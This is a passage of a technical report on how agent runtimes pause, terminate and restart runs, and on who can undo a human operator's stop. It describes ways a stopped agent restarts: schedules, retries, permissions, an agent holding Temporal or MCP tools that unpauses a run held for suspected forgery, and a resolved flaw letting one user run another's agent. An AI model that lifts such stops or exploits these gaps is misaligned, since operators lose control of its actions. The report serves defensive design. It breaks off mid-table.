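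Unlike Workflow Pause, Activity pause can interrupt an attempt that is already running. An activity that sends heartbeats receives a pause error at its next heartbeat and can release its resources before it exits. An activity without heartbeats runs until it finishes. If it succeeds, the workflow receives the result, and if it fails, Temporal does not retry it. Temporal warns that a successful response to the command means only that the service accepted the request.

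The two kinds of pause are independent, so if both are active, someone has to lift both before the activity can continue. The next attempt then starts immediately, without the usual retry delay. An interrupted payment may already have reached the bank, so the new attempt needs the same idempotency key as the old one.

Activity pause leaves a weaker record than Workflow Pause. The web interface shows who paused the activity, when, and any reason given, but only until the activity completes or the workflow closes. The event history never includes an activity pause, whereas it does include a Workflow Pause, which can be looked up for as long as Temporal retains the history.

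Resetting an activity is a separate command from resetting a run, and it is riskier for payments. It restores the activity's full set of retries and also lifts a pause unless the operator adds `--keep-paused`. According to Temporal, if the activity has no heartbeats and is on its second or later attempt, the running attempt continues, but the service rejects its result because the attempt number has changed. The service schedules a new attempt once the running attempt's time limit has passed. If the rejected attempt had paid the supplier, the new one would try to pay again.

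### Does closing a run end it for good?

Temporal's overview of stopping says that cancellation and termination "close a Workflow for good". The closed run takes no further steps, but the work it was doing can start again in three ways.

A reset can reopen a terminated run. In *Manual Workflow reset*, a developer asked Temporal's forum how to reset workflows that had failed or timed out, which are both closed states. The answer was to call the server's reset function. The developer had kept an old version of the web interface, without a reset button, so that colleagues could not reset workflows. But the function is on the server, so it works without the button. The thread did not cover terminated runs, but a reset copies the stored history, and Temporal keeps that history for terminated runs too. It is safer to assume that someone can reset a terminated run until its history is gone.

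Once a run has closed, Temporal by default also lets a new run start under the same workflow ID, though only one run per ID can be open at a time, according to Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id*. For example, the purchasing agent might use the invoice number as its workflow ID. If an operator terminates the run and the supplier's system submits the invoice again, a new run starts from step 1 and could pay the invoice a second time if the first payment attempt reached the bank before the termination.

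Developers can choose one of two stricter policies. "Allow Duplicate Failed Only" blocks a new run only if the previous one completed successfully, so an invoice whose run was terminated can still be run again. "Reject Duplicate" blocks a new run however the previous one ended, but it can check only the closed runs that Temporal still retains. Temporal gives 30 days as the default retention period. In the forum thread *Retention and duplicate workflow policy*, aksdb asked whether a duplicate could run after that period, and a reply confirmed that it could.

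A late approval can start the new run. Temporal's `signal-with-start` command sends a signal to a run, starting one first if none is open. If the manager's "approve" button uses this command, a click after the termination starts a new purchasing agent that already has its approval. "Reject Duplicate" should prevent this while Temporal retains the old run.

A paused run is still open, so by default Temporal rejects a second run with the same ID. But if the caller sets the policy to "Terminate Existing", Temporal terminates the paused run and starts a new one. A program with that setting could undo an operator's pause without sending an unpause command.

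According to Temporal's command reference, `temporal workflow delete` terminates the run if necessary and then removes it with its history. Nobody can then reset the run, but "Reject Duplicate" can no longer block a new run with the same workflow ID, because there is no closed run to check against. Permanently blocking payment of one invoice therefore requires a record outside the run, such as a list of refused invoices that the payment activity checks before it contacts the bank.

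The third way is for the work to continue in a child workflow. According to Temporal's *Parent Close Policy*, Temporal terminates a child by default when its parent closes, but the developer can choose, for each child, to send it a cancel request or leave it running instead. In *Parent and child workflow close policy*, a forum contributor explained that the policy applies no matter why the parent closed. An operator should therefore check each child's policy before terminating a run.

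### Ten minutes under pause and under terminate

Suppose the purchasing agent has also started a child workflow that orders more goods from the same supplier, and has set a timer. When the timer fires, the agent will send the accounts department a progress report. The payment activity sends no heartbeats, and each attempt times out after 120 seconds.

The operator acts at 0 seconds, 20 seconds into a payment attempt that needs 90 more. The child will place its order at 200 seconds, the timer is due at 300, and someone unpauses the run at 600.

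| Seconds | If the operator pauses | If the operator terminates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The workflow code stops, but the payment, child and timer continue | The run closes and, by default, so does the child. The payment continues |
| 90 | The bank pays, and Temporal records the result | The bank pays, and Temporal records nothing |
| 200 | The child orders the goods | No order, unless the developer chose to leave the child running |
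| 300 | The timer fires, but no report goes out | Nothing |
| 600 | The code processes the payment result and the timer, then sends the email and the report | There is no paused run to continue |

Neither command stops the 4,000 euros from being spent. The pause also lets the order go ahead, so an operator who wants to prevent the order has to pause the child workflow separately, using its own workflow ID, before the 200-second mark.

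If the payment attempt instead fails at 90 seconds, the service holds back the retry. During the pause, the history still shows only a scheduled payment, because Temporal writes a failure event only when no retry will follow. When the pause ends at 600 seconds, the retry goes ahead, even though the first attempt may have reached the bank before it failed. If the activity's overall time limit, the Schedule-To-Close Timeout, has expired by then, the workflow code must handle a timeout instead.

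An operator who wants to end the run but keep a record of the payment can pause the run and then terminate it. Pausing the agent and its child at 0 seconds prevents new steps from starting. By 100 seconds the payment attempt has either finished or reached its time limit, and the operator can check the history for a result before terminating both runs. If there is no result, the operator still has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

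## Do other runtimes treat a stopped run as finished?

Most other runtimes don't treat a stopped run as finished, and a command's name doesn't reliably show which ones do. In DBOS, a cancelled run can continue from its last completed step. In Restate, cancelling ends the run, but a user can start a new one from its record. Cloudflare Workflows has a stop command that deletes the run's record.

### Stops that a run can continue from

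DBOS's cancel command works like a pause. According to DBOS's *Workflow Management*, as of November 2026, the command interrupts a run at the start of its next step, and a resume command continues the run from its last completed step. If the operator cancels the purchasing agent during step 4, the payment still goes through, and resuming the run later sends the email. DBOS explains that cancelling a run ends automatic retries and restarts, so the run can then only be restarted manually.

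In the Go version of DBOS, a step can watch for a cancellation and return early. DBOS does not save such a step and runs it again on resume, so a payment step that returned early after contacting the bank could pay twice. An expired timeout or a shutdown also cancels a Go workflow, so a run can have the status "cancelled" even if nobody decided to stop it.

AWS Step Functions closes a stopped execution with the status "aborted", but an operator can resume it for two weeks. As of July 2026, AWS's *RedriveExecution* describes a command that continues a failed, aborted or timed-out execution from the step that did not succeed, with the same identifier and input. An operator who stops the purchasing agent on 1 June can redrive it until 15 June. If the agent was waiting for the manager when it was stopped, step 3 runs again and the manager gets a second request. If it was making the payment, the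 earlier approval stands and the payment step runs again. AWS's *StopExecution*, the reference for the stop command, does not mention redrive, so an operator who reads only that page could think the stop is final.

A redrive also resets the step's timeout and retry count, according to AWS's *Restarting state machine executions with redrive in Step Functions*. A payment step that allows three retries gets all three again, however many it had already used. The redriven execution also keeps its original workflow definition. If an operator stops an agent because of a bug in that definition, redriving the execution runs the bug again, even if a developer has since fixed it. AWS tells developers to start a new execution after changing the definition.

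Restate, Azure Durable Functions and Cloudflare all have a pause separate from termination. Azure calls it "suspend", and Microsoft warns that the request joins a queue with the run's other operations, so the operator has to query the run to learn when it has taken effect. Cloudflare shows the status `waitingForPause` while a run finishes its current work before pausing. Temporal's "Paused" status does not distinguish between a run that is still finishing its current work and one that has paused.

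Restate also pauses a run automatically when the run has used up its retries. Its pause command, added in version 1.6, accepts the name of a whole service, which Temporal's does not. In Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026), an operator pauses every customer-support agent during database maintenance and then resumes them all with one command. The resume command resumes every paused run of the service, which is a hazard if a colleague has paused one of those agents for another reason, such as a suspected forgery.

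OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, leaves the saved state with the application. When an agent needs approval for a tool call, the run returns early with a list of pending calls and a snapshot of its state, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. The application can store the snapshot and pass it back after someone has approved or rejected the calls. OpenAI also gives instructions for resuming a streamed run that a program cancelled partway through. To end such a run for good, someone therefore has to find and delete every copy of the snapshot, wherever the application's developer chose to store them.

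### Closed runs that can start again

Cancelling a run in Restate, which calls a run an invocation, gives the agent's code a chance to clean up. According to Restate's *Managing Invocations*, as of May 2026, an error appears at the next point where the code waits for a result. Restate's example has the same shape as steps 4 and 5: the code pays, then sends a notification, and refunds the payment if it catches the error. The outcome depends on when the request arrives:

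- **Before the payment starts**, the payment does not run, but the refund code does. It has to cope with a payment ID the bank has never seen.
- **During the payment**, the payment finishes, and then the refund runs.
- **After the payment**, the code has no waiting point left, so it sends the notification and finishes normally. The supplier keeps the money.

Cancelling needs a reachable service, because the agent's own code does the cleanup. For services that are gone, Restate offers a kill command, which skips the cleanup. Restate's *Kill an invocation* warns that killing a run does not guarantee consistency for stored state, calls under way or other side effects. Both commands stop the calls that the run is waiting on, but not delayed calls or one-way calls, whose results the caller does not wait for. If the purchasing agent has scheduled an order for tomorrow as a delayed call, the order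 still goes out even if the agent is killed today.

Restate can restart runs that have succeeded or failed, including cancelled runs, which end in a final failed state. "Restart as new" creates a run with a new ID and the original input, and repeats every step. An operator can instead restart from a chosen step and keep the results of the earlier ones. In Restate's example, an insurance agent fails after three people have approved a claim, and the restarted run calculates and pays the reimbursement without asking them again. This saves work when a bug in currency conversion caused the failure. But if an operator had cancelled the purchasing agent because the manager approved a forged invoice, restarting from the payment step would reuse that approval.

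Cloudflare uses the word "terminate" more strictly. According to its *Trigger Workflows*, as of August 2026, nobody can resume a terminated run. But a separate restart command, described in its *Workers API*, starts a run over, either from the beginning or from a named step. Cloudflare sets no condition on the run's status and recommends the command for reusing the ID of a run it still retains. So a terminated purchasing agent can apparently restart at the payment step, using the manager's stored answer.

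Azure's terminate command stops only the run itself. Activities and child runs that the agent has already started continue until they finish, so the payment goes through and so does any order placed by a child. Microsoft's rewind command returns a failed run to the point before its failure without repeating human approvals, but it does not work on terminated runs. A restart command, available for .NET and JavaScript, reruns the work from its original input under the old ID or a new one. Microsoft lists no status that rules out a restart, so the command may well work on a terminated run, although the manager would get a new approval request.

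AWS Lambda, which runs functions on demand, has the strictest rule on stopped runs. It has supported durable executions since December 2025. Its *StopDurableExecution* command terminates any operations in progress and leaves the execution with the status "STOPPED", from which it "cannot be resumed". AWS Step Functions, by contrast, lets developers resume a stopped execution for up to 14 days.

### Stops that delete the state

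Cloudflare's delete command stops a run and removes its stored state in a single call. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the command is available from version 4.125.0 of Wrangler, the company's command-line tool, for up to 100 runs at a time. Restate and Azure require separate steps to end a paused agent and purge it, because Restate's purge command applies to completed runs and Azure's to runs that have completed, failed or been terminated.

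Stored state also expires without a command. On 10 September 2026, Cloudflare cut the default retention period for new workflows on its paid plan from 30 days to seven, while older workflows kept their existing period.

Deleting a run's record also removes the protection against a second run, as in Temporal. Restate uses the records of completed runs to recognise repeated requests, and Cloudflare rejects a new run whose ID belongs to a run it still retains.

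The table orders the commands by what they leave behind, starting with those that allow the same run to continue. "Documentation as of" gives the date of the most recent documentation used for each row.

| Product | Command | State kept | Way back | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBOS | Cancel | Results of completed steps | Resume the same run | 28 November 2026 |
| AWS Step Functions | Stop | History and results of completed steps | Redrive the same run within 14 days | 10 July 2026 |
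| Restate | Pause | Journal of completed steps | Resume the same run | 26 May 2026 |
| Azure Durable Functions | Suspend | History | Resume the same run | 11 June 2026 |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Pause | Results of completed steps | Resume the same run | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pause for approval | Snapshot held by the application | Pass the snapshot back | Undated |
| Restate | Cancel or kill | Journal, for a set period | Start a new run from the beginning or a chosen step | 26 May 2026 |
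| Azure Durable Functions | Terminate | History, until someone purges it | Restart from the beginning; no rewind | 11 June 2026 |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Terminate | Results, for a set period | Restart from the beginning or a named step | 1 September 2026 |
| AWS Lambda | Stop | Record with status "STOPPED" | None for that execution | 5 June 2026 |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Delete | None | None | 24 November 2026 |

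### When LangGraph runs on Temporal

Some agents run on two of these systems at once, so a stop in one may not hold in the other. The official plugin for running LangGraph on Temporal is a pre-release feature that requires version 1.27.0 or later of Temporal's Python SDK. Developers choose whether each node runs as an activity or inside the workflow code. LangGraph still uses a checkpointer if the agent pauses for questions, but Temporal recommends the in-memory one because the event history already provides durability. After a crash, a worker replays the history, which rebuilds the checkpoints in memory.

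Temporal therefore holds the only lasting record, and stopping a run there also stops it in LangGraph. If an operator terminates the run, no LangGraph thread remains in a database for an empty call to continue, though a Temporal reset could still rebuild the thread from the history. LangChain's Agent Server does not host these graphs, so its calls to cancel a run or delete a thread do not affect them.

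Temporal treats a run interrupted in LangGraph as an ordinary open run. When a node calls `interrupt()`, the plugin passes the question to the workflow code, which waits for a signal with the answer. The run's timers and timeouts continue, and a search for runs with the status "Paused" does not return it.

The two pauses can also overlap. In Temporal's recommended design, the manager's screen loads the pending question through a query and returns the answer as a signal. Workflow Pause rejects queries but records signals, so a manager can't load the question during a pause, though one who already has it open can still approve.

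Temporal limits the size of an event history, so a long-running graph may need to close its run and continue in a new one under the same workflow ID. The developer can use the plugin's `cache()` helper to pass the results of finished nodes to the new run. Without those results, the new run can repeat the nodes, including a payment. An operator should use the workflow ID to stop the graph, because the old run ID belongs to a closed run.

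A developer could skip the plugin and put an entire LangGraph agent, with its own Postgres checkpointer, inside one Temporal activity. Temporal and LangGraph would then each keep a lasting record. Terminating the Temporal run would leave the LangGraph thread in Postgres, and any program that called the graph with that thread's ID could continue it.

Helix Agents, an open-source toolkit that runs the same agent on Temporal, Cloudflare or DBOS, is designed to let an agent resume after its Temporal run has closed. According to Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, interrupting an agent on Temporal sends a signal to the workflow, and resuming it starts a new Temporal run from the toolkit's own checkpoint. An interrupted agent's state can therefore remain in Helix's storage while Temporal shows only a closed run, so an operator who terminated every open Temporal run would miss that agent.

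Helix describes an abort, unlike this interrupt, as failing the agent permanently, but its `retry()` method restores failed agents from a checkpoint. If the agent does not acknowledge an interrupt within about ten seconds, the caller gets a timeout error, even though the request stays in force and takes effect later.

### Moving an agent between products

A cancelled run can be resumed in DBOS but not in Restate, so developers who switch between them can misuse the command. Suppose a team on DBOS cancels its purchasing agents before database maintenance and resumes them afterwards. If the team moves to Restate and keeps the same script, the cancel triggers each agent's refund code and ends the runs. Moving in the other direction is more dangerous. A Restate user who cancels a suspicious agent in DBOS may believe it is finished, but the agent can still make payments if someone resumes it.

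The meaning of "rollback" differs even more between runtimes. On LangChain's Agent Server, a rollback cancel deletes a run's checkpoints but doesn't reverse a payment the run has made to a supplier. In Cloudflare, terminating a run with `rollback: true` runs the cleanup code that the developer attached to individual steps, such as a refund after a charge. Cloudflare skips steps without cleanup code, so the option does nothing if the developer wrote none. During cleanup, the agent's status is still "running", which an operator could mistake for a failed stop.

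Terminating a parent run does not always stop its child runs. Temporal terminates them with their parent by default. In Azure they run to completion, and in Cloudflare they run independently of the parent from the start. An operator who terminates the purchasing agent on Azure or Cloudflare therefore has to separately stop the child run that orders goods.

The same agent logic can also wait for different lengths of time in different runtimes. LangGraph waits for the manager indefinitely, but Cloudflare's `waitForEvent` times out after 24 hours by default and raises an error. If the manager took three days to respond, the run would already have failed, unless the developer had set a longer limit or handled the error.

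The runtimes also differ in how long they block a second run with the same ID. If a team on Cloudflare uses invoice numbers as run IDs, it gets an error when the supplier's system submits an invoice again while Cloudflare still retains the first run. On Temporal, the same code would lose that protection as soon as the first run closed, unless the developer chose a stricter policy for reusing IDs.

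## Who or what can restart a stopped run?

Anyone who can start a run can usually restart a stopped one. LangGraph and Temporal also restart runs automatically after crashes, and their recovery code will restart a stopped run unless it finds a record of the stop. By default, neither product offers a latched stop, which stays in force until a named party deliberately lifts it.

### Retries and crash recovery

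With the LangGraph library alone, a retry policy cannot restart a killed run, because the attempt count was in the memory of the process that died. In *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, a post on Restate's blog, Van Dongen (2026) points out that a library cannot supervise itself, so something outside it has to notice the failure and call the agent again. Developers either make the calling program retry or put a queue in front of the agent that reassigns unfinished tasks. Both methods also restart runs that an operator killed on purpose, so an operator who kills the purchasing agent must also find and remove its task, or the next process will pick up the same invoice.

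Temporal keeps the retry count in its service, so after someone kills a worker, another worker makes the next attempt unless the run has been paused or terminated.

LangChain's Agent Server has a built-in queue. According to LangChain's *Scalability and resilience* (2025), each worker records a heartbeat while it executes a run, and if a server crashes, a periodic sweep picks up its unfinished runs. In an orderly shutdown, a server stops taking new runs and gives current ones 180 seconds to finish by default. It then cancels any unfinished runs and puts them back in the queue, and a worker continues each one from its last checkpoint.

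In July 2026, arthurtran-drova reported on LangChain's forum that these shutdowns were interrupting production runs (*Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*). During about two and a half hours of heavy testing, shutdowns cancelled seven runs, and the server resumed them. Two of the seven, which needed more than 20 to 30 minutes, were cancelled and resumed repeatedly until they failed for exceeding the default limit of three attempts, which includes the first.

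The server's limit applies in addition to any retry policy a developer has set for a node. If the payment node makes up to three attempts, and each server attempt resets that count, the purchasing agent could contact the bank 3 × 3 = 9 times. Shutting down a server is therefore a poor way to stop an agent. A cancel call works better because the server marks the run as interrupted and should not queue it again.

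A drained run can also restart automatically. By default, the Agent Server marks a drained run as failed. Since version 0.17, according to LangChain's *Agent Server changelog*, an operator can turn on `FF_RESUME_DRAINED_RUNS` to make the server resume drained runs from their checkpoints. A server that is shutting down can also hand its runs to another one. The setting requires version 1.2.15 of the LangGraph library. By default, a run can drain 50 times before the server gives up on it, and these hand-offs do not count as attempts. An operator who drains the purchasing agent to hold it should check this setting first, or the agent may continue on another machine.

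Some products leave more of this decision to a person. Bernstein, which supervises agent sessions, restarts a crashing agent up to three times within 60 seconds. After that it "parks" the session, keeping it stopped until an operator enters a resume command, according to Bernstein's *Agent crash loops and the parked state*. ByteChef, an automation platform, marks a run as failed after five minutes without a heartbeat. Someone then has to resume the run unless an operator has turned on automatic resumption, according to ByteChef's *Crash Recovery*.

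### Schedules, queued messages and late answers

A schedule can bypass a stop by starting a new run. Suppose a Temporal schedule starts a purchasing agent every night for each unpaid invoice. If an operator terminates one of Monday's runs because they suspect the invoice is forged, the invoice is still unpaid, so the schedule starts another run for it on Tuesday.

Pausing a scheduled run may prevent the next one more effectively than terminating it, because Temporal counts a paused run as active when it checks for overlapping runs. If the schedule's policy skips overlapping runs, Monday's paused run blocks Tuesday's, but if the policy allows overlaps, Tuesday's run starts anyway. The operator can avoid relying on this policy by pausing the schedule, which takes a separate command.

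The Agent Server can also start runs on a schedule, using what LangChain calls cron jobs. Cancelling a run leaves its cron job in place, so the next run still starts on time.

Messages can also restart work, because the Agent Server by default queues those that arrive during a run, according to LangChain's *Double texting*. Since version 0.18, the server reliably moves on to the thread's next run when a queued run is cancelled, so an operator has to cancel every pending run to stop the thread.

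A manager's answer can also arrive after the run that asked for it has ended. For example, an operator may cancel a run while one node is waiting for the manager's answer and a parallel node is still working. Before version 0.17, the server's event-streaming interface rejected the late answer. According to LangChain, this was a bug, and the server now accepts the answer, so the manager can restart an agent that the operator has cancelled.

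On the same interface, the server apparently treats a new message to a thread with one open question as the answer, but it refuses the message if several questions are open. If the supplier can write to the purchasing agent's thread, the payment code could receive a remark about delivery dates instead of the manager's approval. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a node that checks only `if answer:` would then pay. A safer node accepts only one exact value and checks who sent it.

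### Stops in memory and stops in the database

A stop stored only in a process's memory is lost at the next deployment. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment node checks a variable in the program before it contacts the bank. An operator sets the variable to "stopped" at 16:00. At 17:00 a colleague deploys a new version, and the new process starts with the variable's original value, "running". Recovery resumes the run from its checkpoint, and the node reads "running" and sends the payment. If the node read the value from a database table instead, the value would still be "stopped" after the deployment.

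The Agent Server has had faults of this kind. Its development version could rerun cancelled work if the server restarted after a rollback request. Deployed servers use Redis, an in-memory data store, for their run queue, and when a Redis cluster lost a machine, runs could continue despite a cancel or rollback request. LangChain fixed the Redis fault in version 0.17 and the development server's in 0.18. Since version 0.18, a run also stops within one heartbeat interval if its cancel signal is lost.

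Version 0.18 also moved the attempt count and worker heartbeats used for automatic recovery into Postgres. Previously, a Redis restart could erase the heartbeats, causing the sweep to treat every active run as abandoned.

Temporal's service, not the workers, enforces a Workflow Pause, so restarting the workers or deploying new code leaves the pause in force.

Even a stop recorded in a database affects only programs that check for it. A LangGraph checkpoint doesn't record that a run was stopped deliberately, because the "interrupted" status is stored in the Agent Server's record of the run. A maintenance script that loaded the checkpoints through the library and called the graph directly would continue the run without reading that status.

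### What a caller needs

People and other programs need a run's identifier and some form of access to restart it. The table gives the minimum required before a developer adds controls.

| Where the run is | What the caller needs |
|---|---|
| LangGraph library | Thread ID, the graph's code and access to the checkpoint database |
| Agent Server on LangSmith | Thread ID and a LangSmith API key |
| Self-hosted Agent Server | Thread ID and a network connection to the server |
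| Temporal Cloud | Workflow ID and Write permission |
| Self-hosted Temporal | Workflow ID and a network connection to the server |

The identifiers offer little protection, because someone with access to the Agent Server or Temporal can find them by searching for threads or workflows.

LangChain says a self-hosted Agent Server has no authentication by default. A developer can add a function that checks each caller's identity, but when LangChain introduced custom authentication, it said every authenticated user could still access all resources on the server. Anyone with a login could therefore resume the purchasing agent.

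Ownership handlers, which the server calls after it has identified the user, close this gap. On each request, the handler in LangChain's tutorial adds the user's ID to the metadata of anything the user creates and returns a filter, such as `{"owner": "anna"}`. The server applies the filter, so Anna can reach only threads that name her as the owner. A filter can also match a list of allowed users, and a handler can refuse a request.

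Runs inherit the access rules of their thread, except that creating a run has its own handler, `create_run`. Resuming a thread on the server creates a new run, so this handler decides who can resume. The server calls only the most specific handler for each request, so a developer can easily remove the protection by accident. For example, if a developer adds a `create_run` handler to check spending limits but leaves out the ownership filter, the general handler no longer applies to resumption.

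For a time, a caller could also bypass the `create_run` authorization check by using `if_not_exists`, the option that sets what the server does if a thread does not exist. LangChain fixed this in version 0.14, so anyone who relies on the handler to keep a run stopped needs that version or a later one.

Ownership does not keep a stop in force against the owner. If the manager owns the purchasing agent's thread and an operator cancels the run over a forged invoice, the manager can resume it. A developer could try to build a latched stop out of the same parts:

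1. Tag each new thread as "released".
2. Make the `create_run` handler return a filter that requires both the right owner and the "released" tag.
3. Let only operators change the tag, so that an operator can set it to "held".

LangChain documents the filters but not this use of them, so a developer would have to test it. A run that the server requeues already exists and may not pass through `create_run` again, so the operator should cancel the current run as well as change the tag.

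### Can Temporal separate the right to restart from the right to start?

In Temporal Cloud, Temporal's hosted service, the same permission covers stopping and restarting a workflow. Workflows there belong to a namespace, a separate area with its own list of users, and each user has Read, Write or Namespace Admin permission for it. Temporal's *Permissions reference* lists starting, signaling, pausing, unpausing, resetting, terminating and deleting a workflow under Write, along with the calls that workers make to collect their tasks. Temporal's *Roles and permissions* likewise describes Write as the level for operating workflows and running workers.

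Any program that can start a purchasing agent can also unpause one, and so can every worker. An operator who only needs to pause agents must also have the right to start them. An API key has the same permissions as the person or service account it belongs to, so anyone who obtains a worker's key can unpause every run in the namespace.

Temporal's custom roles cannot take away a user's permission to restart a run. According to Temporal's *Manage custom roles*, they are a pre-release feature for administrative operations, such as managing users and namespaces, and they can only add to a user's permissions.

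In Temporal Cloud, a company can at most give its purchasing agents their own namespace and grant Write permission sparingly. Account administrators still have full access to that namespace.

A self-hosted Temporal server can separate the two rights if a developer writes an authorizer, a function that the server calls before each operation to allow or deny it. Without one, Temporal warns, the server allows every request from anyone who can reach it. Temporal's default way of reading access tokens already distinguishes a worker role from a write role. The authorizer also receives the operation's full name and a copy of the request, according to Temporal's reference for the server code, so it could let the supplier's system start purchasing agents and let only an incident team unpause them.

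Such a rule has to cover more than the unpause command, because a caller could also get around a pause by resetting the run or by starting a new one with the "Terminate Existing" policy. Batch operations, which apply one command to many runs, need the same restriction. Since the authorizer receives the whole request, it can check which policy a start command uses.

People can also lift pauses they did not know about. In Temporal, an operator must pause activities one at a time but can unpause them in bulk with a query. Suppose several operators have paused payment activities in different runs, most because the bank's system was down and one because of a suspected forgery. When the bank recovers, an operator who unpauses all the payment activities with one command also releases the one paused for suspected forgery.

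### The Agent Builder flaw and write access to the database

Permissions protect a stopped run only if the server applies them correctly. *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* (0xn3va, 2026) describes a flaw that let one user run an agent as another. Agent Builder, since renamed LangSmith Fleet, is a no-code tool for creating agents and runs on the Agent Server. An attacker who knew the victim's user and account IDs could reach services the victim had connected, such as Slack or Gmail, without the victim doing anything. The attack combined four weaknesses in how the service checked requests, credentials and ownership. LangChain fixed the flaw on 6 February, within hours of the report, and said it had no evidence of exploitation.

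One of the weaknesses was in an ownership handler that let users update only what they owned but did not check whether an update changed the owner. A latched stop built on thread tags would fail in the same way if the owner could edit the tags. The update handler therefore has to reject changes to the hold or the owner unless an operator makes them.

0xn3va also explained that the server identifies the user when a request arrives and stores that identity in the database with the run. The worker that later executes the run reads this record to determine which user the run is for. Someone who can write to the database could therefore create a run in the manager's name, and no handler would check it, because handlers apply only to requests that go through the server.

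Write access to the checkpoints is just as powerful. Anyone with it could change the model's verdict on an invoice, insert the manager's approval or make the payment the next node. An empty call would then continue from the altered state as though the agent had reached it normally. They could also release a stopped agent by deleting its hold from the same database.

An application that uses the LangGraph library directly needs this access to save checkpoints, so its database password allows all of this. Storing the hold in a separate database that the agent's process can read but not change would at least prevent the agent from lifting it with its own credentials.

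### Agents that hold orchestration tools

An agent can restart a run that a person stopped if it has the right tools and credentials. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Sim, a platform for building agents, documents tools that start, signal, cancel, terminate and reset Temporal workflows, and that unpause schedules or trigger them immediately. The PyPI package listing *MCP server for Temporal workflow orchestration* describes a tool that sends one signal to every workflow matching a query. If a model used it to send "approve" to all open purchasing agents, every agent waiting for its manager's approval would go on to pay.

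Temporal has published a sample that closely resembles the purchasing agent. It gives a model tools to start processing an invoice, check its status, approve it and reject it. The sample works well as a demonstration of long-running tools, but the same model can both submit an invoice and approve it. A developer who wants a person to decide would need to take the approval tool away from the model or make the client ask the user before each use.

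Since version 0.18, LangChain's Agent Server has similarly let a program connected through MCP approve, edit or reject tool calls that an agent has paused for human review. The server sends a form and receives an answer, but it cannot detect whether a person or another model filled in the form.

An agent that can run shell commands does not need a special tool to restart a stopped run. Temporal intends Workflow Pause for human operators and advises against calling it from workflow code, but its command line accepts an unpause command from any caller with Write permission. An agent running inside an Agent Server may not need a key. According to 0xn3va, the server skipped authentication when code running inside it called the server's own interface, and treated those calls as coming from the run's current user.

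An agent could restart a run without intending to defy the person who stopped it. For example, a company's maintenance agent might look for stuck workflows to get them moving, and find a purchasing agent that has been paused for two days. The pause event includes the operator's reason, "suspected forgery", but nothing makes the maintenance agent read it before unpausing the run. The tools it would use are documented, but the sources describing them report no incident of this kind. In Temporal Cloud, the simplest precaution is to give the maintenance agent only Read permission, so that it can report a stuck run but not restart it.

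### What the logs record about a restart

The quality of the record depends on how the run restarted. When someone lifts a Workflow Pause, Temporal adds an event containing the client's identity, a reason and a request ID (*WorkflowExecutionUnpausedEventAttributes*). Here too the client supplies the identity, so the Principal field, where an operator has turned it on, is better evidence of who acted. The reason is free text, so a maintenance agent could write only "resolved", which wouldn't help an investigator.

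Temporal Cloud's separate audit log does not fill this gap because, according to Temporal's *Audit Logs*, it covers administrative operations and leaves out workflow events such as starts and terminations. It does record who created an API key or gave someone access to a namespace, and Temporal can supply entries from the past 30 days. An investigator could use the event history to find when a run resumed and the audit log to find who had recently gained the right to resume it. Only account owners and global administrators can read the audit log, so the person who ordered the stop may have to ask one of them.

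Activity pauses leave no lasting record, so if a payment runs after an improper unpause, its successful completion can erase the trace of that unpause.

LangChain's Agent Server records more about stops than about restarts. Since version 0.16, a cancelled run has carried a message showing whether the cause was a cancel call, a lost connection, a newer run that replaced it, or the deletion of its assistant (the agent's saved configuration). The changelog for versions 0.16 to 0.18 lists no equivalent message for a resume. A resume appears as another run on the thread, and its record includes the user if the developer has set up authentication. The server adds the cron job's ID to scheduled runs. Since version 0.18, it has ignored any such ID supplied by a caller, so a caller cannot pass off a manual restart as a scheduled one.

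A developer can have the agent's own code collect the missing reason. The value that resumes an `interrupt()` can hold more than "yes" or "no", so the purchasing agent could require the manager's name, the invoice number and a written reason, and refuse to continue without them. If the node that calls `interrupt()` returns these as part of the agent's state, LangGraph saves them in the next checkpoint. In Python's "sync" mode, it does this before the payment node starts. The name should come from the login, since anyone can type the manager's name into a form.

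## What goes wrong when a stopped run is resumed?

When a stopped run is resumed, the agent may repeat an action it has already taken or take one that nobody wants any more. The purchasing agent can make both mistakes. Suppose the manager approves the invoice on Monday, and an operator stops the run before the agent contacts the bank. On Tuesday the supplier withdraws the invoice. On Wednesday a recovery script and a colleague independently resume the run, and both have permission to do so. The agent may then pay the 4,000 euros twice, although the company no longer owes the money.

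A duplicated payment and a stale approval are separate faults. An idempotency key can prevent the duplicate, but it does nothing about the approval.

### Six rules for resuming a run

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six properties that a framework should preserve when a run stops and continues.

| Property | What it requires | What a breach could do to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
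| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last stored state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log | The agent starts again from an empty state |
| Effect exactly-once | No external effect happens twice on the same branch of a run | The bank pays twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone goes back to a question and answers it differently, the new branch uses the new answer | The manager's "reject" counts as "approve" |
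| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks the declared format | A checkpoint with a missing amount makes the thread unreadable |
| Consume-once | One answer releases the run once, and a repeat of that answer does nothing | One approval releases two payments |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same stored state make the same choice about what to run again | One restart skips the payment and another repeats it |

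Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. If "approve" arrives twice for one question, the second message could be an accidental repeat, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which should run. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases, the framework has to treat them alike and will handle one of them wrongly. Khan proves that choosing at random does not help. LangGraph's resume call does not distinguish a repeat from a fork, whereas DBOS has a separate command for forking a workflow.

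Khan also modelled the six properties in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. A program checked every state the model could reach, 7.4 million in the larger version, and found no violation. The six properties are therefore compatible with one another, but the check does not show whether any product satisfies them.

### Five frameworks, tested without a language model

In July 2026, Khan tested five Python frameworks for building agents. The tests replaced model calls with ordinary functions, so the results did not depend on model output. A counter recorded every external effect, and the tests with database storage also wrote each effect to a separate ledger on disk. Some tests crashed the run with an error. Others used SIGKILL to end the process immediately, but only after a particular write had reached storage, so the timing could not vary.

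| Framework | Version | Main results |
|---|---|---|
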